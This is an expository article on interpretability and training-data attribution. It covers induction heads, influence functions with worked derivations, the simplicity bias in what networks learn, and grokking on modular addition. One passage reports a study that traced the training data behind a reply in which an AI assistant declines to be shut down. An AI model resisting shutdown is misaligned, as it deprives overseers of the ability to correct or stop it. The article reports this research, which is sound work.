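# Connecting training-data attribution with mechanistic and developmental interpretability

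## What do data attribution and interpretability each explain?

Training-data attribution and mechanistic interpretability are two branches of research into why neural networks behave as they do. Attribution researchers estimate how much each training example contributed to a given property of a trained model. Interpretability researchers try to identify the parts of the model that carry out a computation. Researchers in a newer branch, developmental interpretability, follow those parts through training to find out when they formed. The branches developed largely separately, with their own methods and standards of proof.

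A simple example shows what data attribution and interpretability can each explain. Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a language model will usually continue with "sat on the mat". The example comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic.

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its parameters are the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For one token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly.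 Each training step computes the gradient on a batch of text and then moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. Training repeats this step many thousands of times. Checkpoints are copies of the parameters saved at intervals during training.

### The copying circuit, its date and its sources

Researchers understand the parts that do the copying fairly well, at least in small models. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks in which each layer computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. Unlike the parameters, activations change with every input. An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information between tokens. At each position, it assigns weights to earlier positions and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the current position's activations.

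In the models that Olsson and colleagues reverse-engineered, copying needs two heads in different layers. The first head writes into each token's activations which token came before it, so the activations at "sat" record that the previous token was "cat". At the latest "cat", the second head, called the induction head, attends to the position that has "cat" recorded as its previous token and raises the probability of the token there, which is "sat". The two heads form a circuit, a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. Because larger models are harder to reverse-engineer, Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time, and it must make that token more likely. The tokens are random so that the model cannot have memorized them as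 a phrase.

Heads are not always the right units, though. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review evidence that single neurons and single heads often respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few learned directions out of many:

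$$x \approx \sum_i a_i d_i, \quad \text{with most } a_i = 0.$$

Its training penalizes both reconstruction error and the amount of activity among the $a_i$, in the hope that each direction $d_i$ will stand for one thing a person can name.

All of this describes the mechanism in the trained model. The account of the two heads would be just as true if the model had learned copying from poetry or source code.

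The point in training when the circuit forms is also known fairly precisely. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th, a rough gauge of how well it uses context. The gap was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) before about 2.5 billion tokens of training, and roughly 0.4 nats from about 5 billion tokens onward. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the loss curve has a visible bump there. A one-layer model, which has no second layer for the circuit's second head, never went through the change.

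The form of the training data can affect when a mechanism emerges during training. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a modified transformer on a minimal task and found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length would roughly quadruple that time.

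Still, a window of 2.5 billion tokens contains a lot of text, and we can't tell from the timing alone which of it mattered. The timing doesn't establish the cause either. Olsson and colleagues point out that the model may then acquire a broader ability to combine layers, with induction heads as only one result.

Data attribution is needed to identify the training text behind a mechanism. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) estimates which training samples contributed most to induction heads in Pythia, a family of openly released language models. High-ranking samples include XML files with recurring tags, LaTeX source, code, database rows and a line of junk that repeats one four-letter string. This is roughly what one would expect for a copying mechanism. But a ranked list of documents doesn't show what computation the model learned. The same files could contribute heavily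 to a model that stored the most common XML tags or to one that learned a general copying rule.

Rankings sometimes hint at how a model generalizes. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) ranked training passages by their influence on a reply in which an AI assistant declines to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passages shared the reply's theme, and one was a scene with a lonely ship's computer. This suggests that the larger model generalizes more abstractly, but it doesn't show which internal parts are responsible.

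### The influence function

The direct way to learn what a training example contributed is to delete it, train again and compare the two models. Doing this for every example in a training set of millions would take millions of training runs. An influence function replaces the retraining with a calculation on the finished model. The derivation below follows *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

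Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$ with parameters $\theta$. Training on $n$ examples minimizes the average loss $L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(z_i;\theta)$ and arrives at $\hat\theta$. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, and write $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ for the new minimum. At a minimum the gradient vanishes:

$$\nabla L(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

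Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction of parameter space. What a researcher usually wants is the effect on some quantity $f(\theta)$, the query, for instance the loss on the sentence about the cat. The chain rule supplies it:

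$$I(z) = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta).$$

The influence is minus the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the training gradient. The training gradient describes how the example pulls on the parameters, and the query gradient describes which parameter movements affect the query. The inverse Hessian accounts for the curvature of the loss. The same pull moves the parameters a long way in a direction where the loss is flat, and hardly at all where it curves sharply, because there the rest of the data holds them in place. Deleting an example means setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change in the query is $-I(z)/n$. If the query is itself a loss, a negative $I(z)$ means the example is helpful.

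Influence can be checked by hand for the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which is 4. The mean is the $\theta$ that minimizes the average of $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z_i)^2$, so finding it counts as training a model with one parameter. If the query is the parameter itself, the query gradient is 1. The Hessian is also 1, and the gradient for the example 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$. The influence of the 10 is therefore $+6$, and the predicted effect of deleting it is $-6/5 = -1.2$. The mean of the remaining numbers is 2.5, so the true effect is larger, at $2.5 - 4 = -1.5$.

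The gap comes from treating a whole deletion as if it were a tiny change of weight. With extra weight $\varepsilon$ on the 10, the exact minimum moves by

$$\frac{6\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon},$$

and the influence function keeps only the $6\varepsilon$. The denominator is the curvature of the reweighted loss. Deleting one example in five takes away a fifth of the curvature, so the remaining four numbers hold the mean in place less firmly than the formula assumes, and $-1.2/0.8$ gives the correct $-1.5$. With a million examples this particular error would be about one part in a million.

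Neural networks pose a bigger problem because the derivation assumes a bowl-shaped loss and a model that has reached its minimum, and large networks satisfy neither condition. Researchers disagree about how well the estimates still work on language models. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found no attribution method that was best on every task it tested.

There is also the matter of size. A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries. Even the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, would need about 200 trillion of them, and inverting the matrix takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) gets around this with a series of simplifications. It replaces the Hessian with a related matrix built from products of gradients, which needs no second derivatives and never has negative curvature. It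 ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block per layer. Within a layer, the gradient of each weight is the activation entering that weight times the gradient at its output. EK-FAC treats these two quantities as statistically independent, so the block for layer $l$ splits into two much smaller matrices:

$$G_l \approx A_{l-1} \otimes S_l.$$

$A_{l-1}$ averages products of incoming activations, and $S_l$ averages products of output gradients. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this split reduces the number of entries from about 281 trillion to 34 million. The method then computes the eigenvectors of the two matrices and measures the curvature again along each direction they define. Inversion then only requires dividing, in each direction, by the sum of the measured curvature and a small damping constant, which prevents very large values where the curvature is close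 to zero.

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters, compared with the previous record of 300 million. Its accuracy was close to that of the older iterative method, and it needed only a small fraction of the computation. They applied it only to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately, so their calculation left out the attention heads, which contain the copying circuit.

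### Testing claims about data and claims about mechanisms

An influence score predicts how a change to the training data would affect the model, and the standard test is to make that change, retrain and measure the result. Removing a single example from a large network's training data is rarely a conclusive test. Deng and colleagues note that the resulting model is often indistinguishable from the original, even after averaging over several random starting points, so researchers usually change many examples together. Chen and colleagues blocked the gradients of the most influential samples, at most a tenth of the total, during the period when induction heads form, and the heads formed late or weakly. Duplicating such samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random samples had no comparable effect, so the loss of data alone is unlikely to explain the delay.

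The linear datamodeling score turns the retraining test into a single number. An experimenter draws random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data, trains a model on each and records the query. The attribution method predicts the same quantities by adding up the scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in each subset. The score is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two lists:

$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{f(\hat\theta_{S_j})\big\},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{z_i \in S_j}\tau_i\big\}\Big).$$

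A value of 1 means the method ranked every subset correctly. Tens to hundreds of retrained models are enough for a stable value, regardless of dataset size. This takes far less compute than retraining after deleting each example in turn, but it still takes a lot of compute for a large language model.

A method can get a high score and still misjudge the size of the effects. In the earlier example of five numbers, the influence function predicts that leaving out each number in turn changes the mean by +0.6, +0.4, +0.2, 0 and −1.2, and the true changes are +0.75, +0.5, +0.25, 0 and −1.5. The ranking is perfect, so the score is 1, although every nonzero estimate is a fifth too small. Adding up the estimates for single documents can also give the wrong total. If two documents contain the same fact, removing both may have a large effect even if removing either one has little.

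Claims about mechanisms have different tests, such as ablation, in which the experimenter removes a component from the trained model and measures what is lost. Olsson and colleagues did this more than 50,000 times across 34 transformers. In small attention-only models, almost all of the gain from context depended on induction heads. They did not ablate their full-scale models, so the evidence there is mainly correlational.

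Patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on a clean input and a corrupted one, copies a single activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and checks whether the original answer comes back. In the copied-phrase example, the corrupted text might begin "The dog sat on the mat" and still end with "The cat", so the induction head finds no match. If the circuit works as described, restoring the first head's output at "sat", which encodes that "cat" came before, should make "sat" likely again.

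Both tests apply to one checkpoint at a time, and the result can differ at another. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), cutting the direct path from first-layer heads to the output of a small transformer lowered the trained model's accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. At earlier checkpoints, the same heads had helped lower the loss.

Claims about timing should also be tested by intervention. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single layer could match a token by the token before it. With this change, one-layer models did learn to use context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. This is better evidence than two changes happening at the same time in training, though it is again strongest for small models.

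### The case for joining the fields

The two fields' methods have more in common than their separate literatures suggest. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) points out that both fields perturb something and measure the result, approximate the perturbation with gradients, or fit a linear model to many perturbations. Leave-one-out retraining is in this sense the counterpart of patching, but it takes more compute because it requires training a new model, while patching requires only one more run of a trained model.

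*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger reason than shared techniques for merging data attribution and interpretability. Two networks can reach the same training loss by different internal computations and then behave differently on new inputs, so the loss cannot distinguish them. For example, a network with a large table of common phrases and a network with an induction head might do equally well on text full of familiar repetitions, but only the second would copy a string it had never seen. Most methods for making models behave as intended, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or on human preferences, change the training data, and so shape the internal computation only indirectly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that developers need to understand the whole path from data to internal structure to behaviour. They try to describe that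 path mathematically using singular learning theory, a theory of learning for models in which many parameter settings compute the same function.

They respond to two objections. The first is that trial and error has been enough so far. They reply that tinkerers built the steam engine before anyone had a theory of heat, but high-pressure engines were dangerous until engineers had one. The analogy is suggestive, but it can't show that neural networks are a similar case. The second objection is that the path is too complicated to understand, so effort would be better spent on safeguards at deployment. In response, they point to the interpretable structure that researchers have found in large models using sparse autoencoders, but they grant that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

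Extending influence functions to a model's internals takes little technical change, because their derivation doesn't require the query $f$ to be a loss. Deng and colleagues define attribution broadly enough to include a model's internal states. Chen and colleagues use a measure of one attention head's behaviour as $f$ and restrict the gradients and the Hessian to that head's parameters. A claim about copying can then be tested by ablating the head, which should stop the copying, and by removing the influential documents from the training data, which should delay the head's formation.

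## In what order do networks learn the statistics of their data?

The coarsest way to trace a model's behaviour to its training data is to link a period of training to a property of the whole dataset, such as how often each word occurs. Such a property doesn't come from any single document, so this kind of attribution can't rank individual examples. But it is fairly easy to test, because an experimenter can build a dataset that has the property and little else. In most such experiments, networks learn simple statistics of their data before complicated ones, a tendency called the distributional simplicity bias.

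### Low-order and high-order statistics

The order of a statistic is the number of input values one has to look at together to compute it. In a set of ship photographs, the average brightness of one pixel is a first-order statistic. The covariance of two pixels, which measures whether they tend to be bright in the same photographs, is second-order. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at once and can carry information that the lower orders lack. Suppose every image has three pixels, each black or white, and belongs to one of two classes depending on whether its number of white pixels is even or odd. In both classes, each pixel is white half the time and one pixel gives no information about another, so one has to look at all three together to tell the classes apart.

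For text, the counterparts are n-gram frequencies, which measure how often runs of n tokens occur. In "the cat sat on the mat", with each word as a token, "the" makes up a third of the tokens, which is a single-token (unigram) frequency. "Cat" and "mat" each follow "the" half of the time, which are bigram frequencies. Only "mat" follows "on the", which is a trigram frequency.

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) proved that the correspondence between image statistics and text statistics is exact. They represent each token as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary is just "apple" and "pear", the sequence "apple apple pear" becomes (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1). Averaging the second number times the fifth over a whole dataset gives the probability that a sequence has "pear" first and "apple"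 third. Averages of products, which are used to calculate means and covariances, therefore become frequencies of token combinations, including combinations with gaps.

### Training on simplified copies

*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reported that image classifiers trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, start out essentially linear and grow more complex, but it did not explain why. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) focused on the data rather than the function. They trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on three imitations of it. They made the crudest imitation by sampling from a Gaussian distribution fitted to each class, which preserves only the class's means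 and covariances. The other two, which were more realistic, came from two kinds of generative network. Every run started from the same initial parameters and was tested on real photographs.

For about 50 steps, the network trained on Gaussian samples was as accurate as the one trained on real photographs. The networks trained on the two more realistic imitations matched the accuracy of the one trained on photographs for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

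This is a retraining test applied to a property of a dataset. Removing everything except means and covariances did not change accuracy in the first 50 steps, so the network was probably using little else. The evidence is weaker above second order. No distribution has a chosen third-order structure and nothing beyond it, so Refinetti and colleagues had to use generative networks instead. The imitations these networks produce differ in overall realism, so the experiment can't show when third-order statistics start to matter.

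### Testing on synthetic data

Belrose and colleagues reversed the design by training on real data and testing the checkpoints on synthetic data. If a network uses only statistics up to some order, then giving an image the low-order statistics of another class should change the network's prediction, and destroying the higher-order statistics should not reduce its accuracy.

To give images another class's statistics, they used optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least average change. For a single pixel with mean $\mu_P$ and standard deviation $\sigma_P$ in the original class, and $\mu_Q$ and $\sigma_Q$ in the target class, the edit is

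$$T(x) = \mu_Q + \frac{\sigma_Q}{\sigma_P}\,(x - \mu_P).$$

If a pixel's brightness averages 0.4 with a spread of 0.1 among aeroplanes, and 0.6 with a spread of 0.2 among birds, a brightness of 0.5 in an aeroplane image becomes 0.8. A matrix version adjusts all pixels together, so it also transfers the covariances between them. To a person, an aeroplane edited this way still looks like an aeroplane with odd colours. But after about 1,000 training steps, one family of networks (ConvNeXt V2) assigned more than 40% of such images to the target class, where guessing would give 10%.

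Belrose and colleagues removed higher-order statistics by sampling the most random images compatible with a class's low-order statistics. Accuracy peaked early on images that matched only first-order statistics, and later and higher on images that also matched the covariances. Early in training, some networks classified images made of independently sampled pixels more accurately than real images.

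These effects mostly disappeared by the end of training (about 65,000 steps), when accuracy on the synthetic images had often fallen below 10%. Accuracy declined little on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, probably because means and covariances are enough to draw a recognizable digit. For photographs of house numbers, no network ever did better than guessing on the first-order images. Belrose and colleagues suspect that the colours, fonts and backgrounds vary too much for single pixels to be informative. So the ordering doesn't guarantee a noticeable first-order stage.

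For text, they used Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted unigrams and bigrams in Pythia's training corpus, generated sequences from those counts alone, and measured each checkpoint's loss on them. The loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, within the first 0.2% of training, and did so earlier for unigram sequences than for bigram sequences. The loss then rose until about step 1,000, as the models learned patterns that the synthetic text lacks.

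After that it fell again, which never happened with images. The likely reason is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from the text it is given. In early checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter model, the loss was the same at every position in a sequence. After step 8,000, the loss on bigram sequences declined over the course of each sequence, as expected if the model were estimating the bigram frequencies from the sequence itself. A low loss on bigram text is therefore probably due to bigram frequencies learned in training at step 200, but to in-context learning at step 100,000. On sequences built from 3-grams and 4-grams, the loss never rose, though the 3-gram curve leveled off at about the same time.

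### Longer patterns and other models

Counting n-grams soon becomes impractical because the number of possible n-grams grows exponentially with n. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem with a simplified transformer whose depth limits how many tokens can interact. Its attention weights depend only on position, and it squares its activations between layers. Squaring a sum such as $a+b$ gives a term containing the product $ab$, so each additional layer multiplies more tokens together. A model with $L$ layers can represent interactions among at most $2^{L-1}+1$ tokens, which need not be adjacent.

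Rende and colleagues trained such models with two, four and six layers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and used them to generate copies of the stories with interactions among at most 3, 9 and 33 tokens, respectively. The 3-token copy contains phrases like "He was very hungry lion the with not". They then trained an ordinary four-layer transformer to fill in hidden words in the real stories and tested it on the copies. Its loss on the 3-token copy barely changed after 10,000 steps. On the 9-token copy, the loss stopped falling after about 30,000 steps, and on the 33-token copy it was still falling at 100,000. A small model trained to predict the next token showed the same sequence. The main weakness is that the sampling method altered real stories word by word, so the copies may retain structure they should have lost.

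The n-gram ordering has since held up well in replication. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared the predictions of 1,418 checkpoints with n-gram probabilities for n from 1 to 5. The checkpoints came from transformer, Mamba and RWKV models, and none of the test sentences appeared in the training data. In every model, the correlation with unigram probability peaked first, followed by the correlations with longer n-grams in order of length. At the unigram peak, a linear combination of word frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context explained 86% to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. That share later fell, most in the largest models, but it was above half throughout training except in the first steps. Even late in training, the models gave common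 words more probability than the 5-gram frequencies warranted.

Other recent work extends the result. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) measures when models learn individual tokens. It finds that they first learn tokens predictable from a short context, and learn others steadily later as the context they require grows past 256 tokens. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports the same bias in networks that generate images by removing noise.

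Early in training, models may generalize over categories of words and not simply store word pairs. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026), models learning an artificial language with nested word categories began by treating all words in a broad category as interchangeable. They therefore predicted sequences that had never occurred in training, which a literal table of bigrams would not do. The result is still compatible with models learning short patterns first.

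### When features form

If the early period is about frequencies, one might expect the interpretable features inside the model to come later. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, tested this with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads many checkpoints at once. They applied it to 32 checkpoints each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Writing $a^c(x)$ for the activations at checkpoint $c$ on token $x$, the crosscoder computes one shared list of features $f(x)$ and reconstructs every checkpoint from it:

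$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\, a^c(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat a^c(x) = W^c_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^c.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets weak activations to zero. Each column of $W^c_{\text{dec}}$ gives one feature's direction at checkpoint $c$. The training penalty shrinks the column towards zero at checkpoints where the feature isn't needed, so the column's length shows how strongly the feature is present. To check this, Ge and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect features from the activations of single checkpoints. The classifiers made fewer errors when the column was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error.

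Some features were present at random initialization and slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Before that, the models' unigram and bigram predictions had come close to the true frequencies, and the training loss had approached the lowest value that such predictions allow. Ge and colleagues therefore divide training into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase.

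The timing fits Belrose and colleagues' finding that Pythia's loss on unigram and bigram text stopped rising at about the same step. But both studies use the same published checkpoints, which skip from step 512 to step 1,000, so neither shows exactly when the change happened. A crosscoder also finds only sparse features. If a model stores frequencies in a form that is active on nearly every token, the crosscoder would miss it, and the model would seem to have learned less in the early phase than it had.

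Within the feature-learning phase, simpler features have a modest tendency to come first. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of peak strength, which accounts for about a tenth of the variance. The order is clearer between particular types of feature. In the larger model, features that record the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and features for copying repeated text mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. One would expect this order if the copying circuit needs previous-token information as input. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), a separate crosscoder study, likewise reports that detectors for particular tokens give way to detectors for grammatical categories.

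Ge and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the model's behaviour. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", they ranked features by their estimated effect on choosing the plural verb. Features for plural nouns had formed before those that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Removing a few dozen top-ranked features disrupted the model's performance on the task, and keeping only those features largely preserved it. This is good evidence about what the features do, but it doesn't connect them to any particular training text.

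### Why low orders come first

The clearest explanation comes from a case simple enough to solve. Refinetti and colleagues analysed a single artificial neuron that learns to separate two classes, labelled $y = \pm 1$. The neuron computes a weighted sum $\lambda = \sum_j w_j x_j$ (up to scaling) and passes it through an S-shaped function. Expanding that function around zero gives the average change in each weight:

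$$\dot w_i \propto \sum_{k \ge 0} \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda^k x_i\,(b_k\, y - c_k)\big],$$

where $b_k$ and $c_k$ are constants. Because $\lambda$ is itself a sum of inputs, the term with $\lambda^k$ contains products of $k+1$ inputs. The term for $k=0$ depends only on class means, and it moves the weights towards the difference between them, $m = \mu_+ - \mu_-$. Adding the next term brings in covariances and turns the weights towards $\Sigma^{-1}m$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs differ equally between the classes, but one has four times the variance of the other. At first both get the same weight. Later the noisier input gets only a quarter of the other's. Fourth-order statistics supply a further correction. The boundary between the classes is a straight line throughout, so the neuron uses increasingly complex statistics without ever computing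 a more complex kind of function.

Belrose and colleagues offer a more general argument, based on expanding the loss around the average input $\mu$. For a single input number it reads

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x)] = L(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}L''(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^2] + \tfrac{1}{6}L'''(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^3] + \dots$$

For inputs between 0 and 1, the averages tend to shrink as the order increases, and the factorials in the denominators grow quickly. The low-order terms should therefore account for most of the loss at initialization, and training should reduce them first. This argument is a heuristic, since it assumes the higher derivatives start out well behaved.

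Refinetti and colleagues give a reason to doubt that any such account covers all of training. Once a network responds to all third-order statistics, two imitation datasets that differ in those statistics should produce different accuracies almost immediately. Their two realistic imitations almost certainly differ in this way, yet the accuracies stayed similar for much longer. Perhaps only some of the higher-order structure is relevant at any given time.

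Depth seems to be another cause. In the two-layer version of the model that Rende and colleagues analysed, the prediction has the form

$$y = \sum_j a_j\Big(x_j + \big(\textstyle\sum_k B_{jk}x_k\big)^2\Big).$$

The weights $a_j$ multiply the inputs directly, so they start learning pairwise relations immediately. The gradient for $B_{jk}$ has $a_j$ and $B$ itself as factors, so it stays close to zero while these are small. $B$ can grow only from a small nonzero starting value, and only if the data contain three-way correlations that make its growth reduce the loss. In a three-layer model trained on artificial data, the layers did change in order from last to first.

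Refinetti and colleagues found the same ordering in a network that had already trained on a different image collection. This makes it less likely that the ordering comes from random initial weights, which average over many inputs and so might favour low-order statistics. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction may be the main cause, since three architectures pass through the same phases. It can't be the only cause, because image classifiers show a similar ordering. In text, a bigram is at least as common as any trigram that contains it, so we can't tell from n-gram comparisons alone whether models learn short patterns first or frequent ones.

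### Do models contain a bigram component?

If an early language model's predictions match those of a bigram table, that doesn't show that the model contains such a table and later adds to it, because different mechanisms can make the same predictions. A phrase table and an induction head, for example, may do so on familiar text. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that one can predict a property of training by fitting a curve to past runs without understanding what drives it.

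Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for the component directly. They froze a trained model and learned a mask $M$ that keeps some parameters and sets the rest to zero, minimizing

$$\text{CrossEntropy}\big(P_{\text{bigram}},\ \text{model}_M\big) + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert M\rVert_1}{|M|}.$$

The first term rewards bigram predictions, and the second rewards keeping few parameters. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, keeping 0.17% of the parameters (not counting the embeddings, which convert tokens to vectors and back) was enough to produce token losses that had a correlation of 0.96 with the bigram model's. Most of these parameters were in MLP layers, with the largest share in the first. Removing them severely damaged the full model's predictions, while removing a random set of the same size and layout had almost no effect.

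The subnetwork reproduced bigrams best at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions were closest to bigrams. It was still present at the end of training, in a less compact form. So the period when a model behaves like a bigram table is a poor guide to when the corresponding parameters are in place.

The controls are a reason for more caution. With no pressure to keep the mask small, Chang and Bergen found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.90 in an untrained copy of the same model. When they gave the untrained copy the trained model's embeddings, the correlation rose to 0.986, against 0.987 for the fully trained model. A search over a billion parameters can evidently build a bigram predictor from random ones if the embeddings are good. The ablation result shows that the parameters found in the trained model matter, but the damage is general, since the model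 ends up repeating a single frequent token. Chang and Bergen therefore don't claim that language models make bigram predictions as an intermediate step. They also didn't test whether the subnetwork would change to match if they retrained a model on text with altered bigram frequencies, which would have tied the subnetwork to the data more directly.

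## How does training data decide between memorizing and general rules?

A network that fits its training data perfectly may have memorized the examples, or it may have learned a rule that produces them. Researchers mostly use small artificial tasks to study what determines which one it does. In these tasks, they know the rule in advance and can look for it both in the network's answers to new inputs and in its parameters.

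### Grokking

The standard task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, sums wrap around to zero at 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network receives two numbers and an equals sign as tokens and must output the sum. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs, so an experimenter can train on some of them and test on all the rest.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking* that networks trained on small tasks of this kind can go from chance to perfect accuracy on unseen questions long after fitting the training questions. They named this effect grokking and found that smaller training sets need more training before it happens.

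*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs. The model soon answered every training question correctly. Accuracy on the other questions stayed low until around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set) and then rose to nearly 100%.

They then worked out from the parameters how the trained network adds. It places each number on a circle and combines rotations. For a frequency $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, the embeddings turn $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and do the same for $b$. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values together. With $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$, the products give the cosine of the summed angle,

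$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y,$$

and the matching sine. The last step gives every candidate answer $c$ a logit, the score that the network converts into a probability:

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The network used five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At the right answer, $a+b-c$ is either 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1. A single frequency would be unreliable. An answer that is wrong by 8 still has a cosine of 0.998 at $k=14$, but its cosine is −0.990 at $k=35$. When all five cosines are added with equal weight, this wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right answer scores 5.

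This formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, and keeping only those five lowered it by 70%.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final circuit, they could look for it earlier in training. They measured the loss when they kept only the circuit's five frequencies, and the training loss when they removed only those five. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network fitted the training data without using the five frequencies, so it was memorizing. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, removing them raised the training loss more and more, so the circuit was forming even though the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, a phase they call cleanup, the memorized answers faded and the test loss suddenly dropped.

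So the abrupt jump in accuracy comes at the end of a gradual change, and dating the circuit by the network's behaviour would place it thousands of epochs too late. But the two measures can't predict the jump in a new task, because computing them requires knowing the final circuit.

The parameters shrank during the last two phases, which suggests a role for weight decay, a common training technique that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization (any pressure towards simpler or smaller solutions). With enough data, the delay disappeared, and training and test loss fell together.

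### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer an account that connects weight decay to the amount of data. Training with weight decay minimizes

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Once a network answers every training question correctly, training can lower the first term further by making the correct logits larger. That usually takes larger parameters, which the second term penalizes. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small parameter norm $\lVert\theta\rVert$. When a memorizing circuit and a general circuit both fit the data, training can reduce the total by shifting norm to the more efficient one. This leads to grokking if the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

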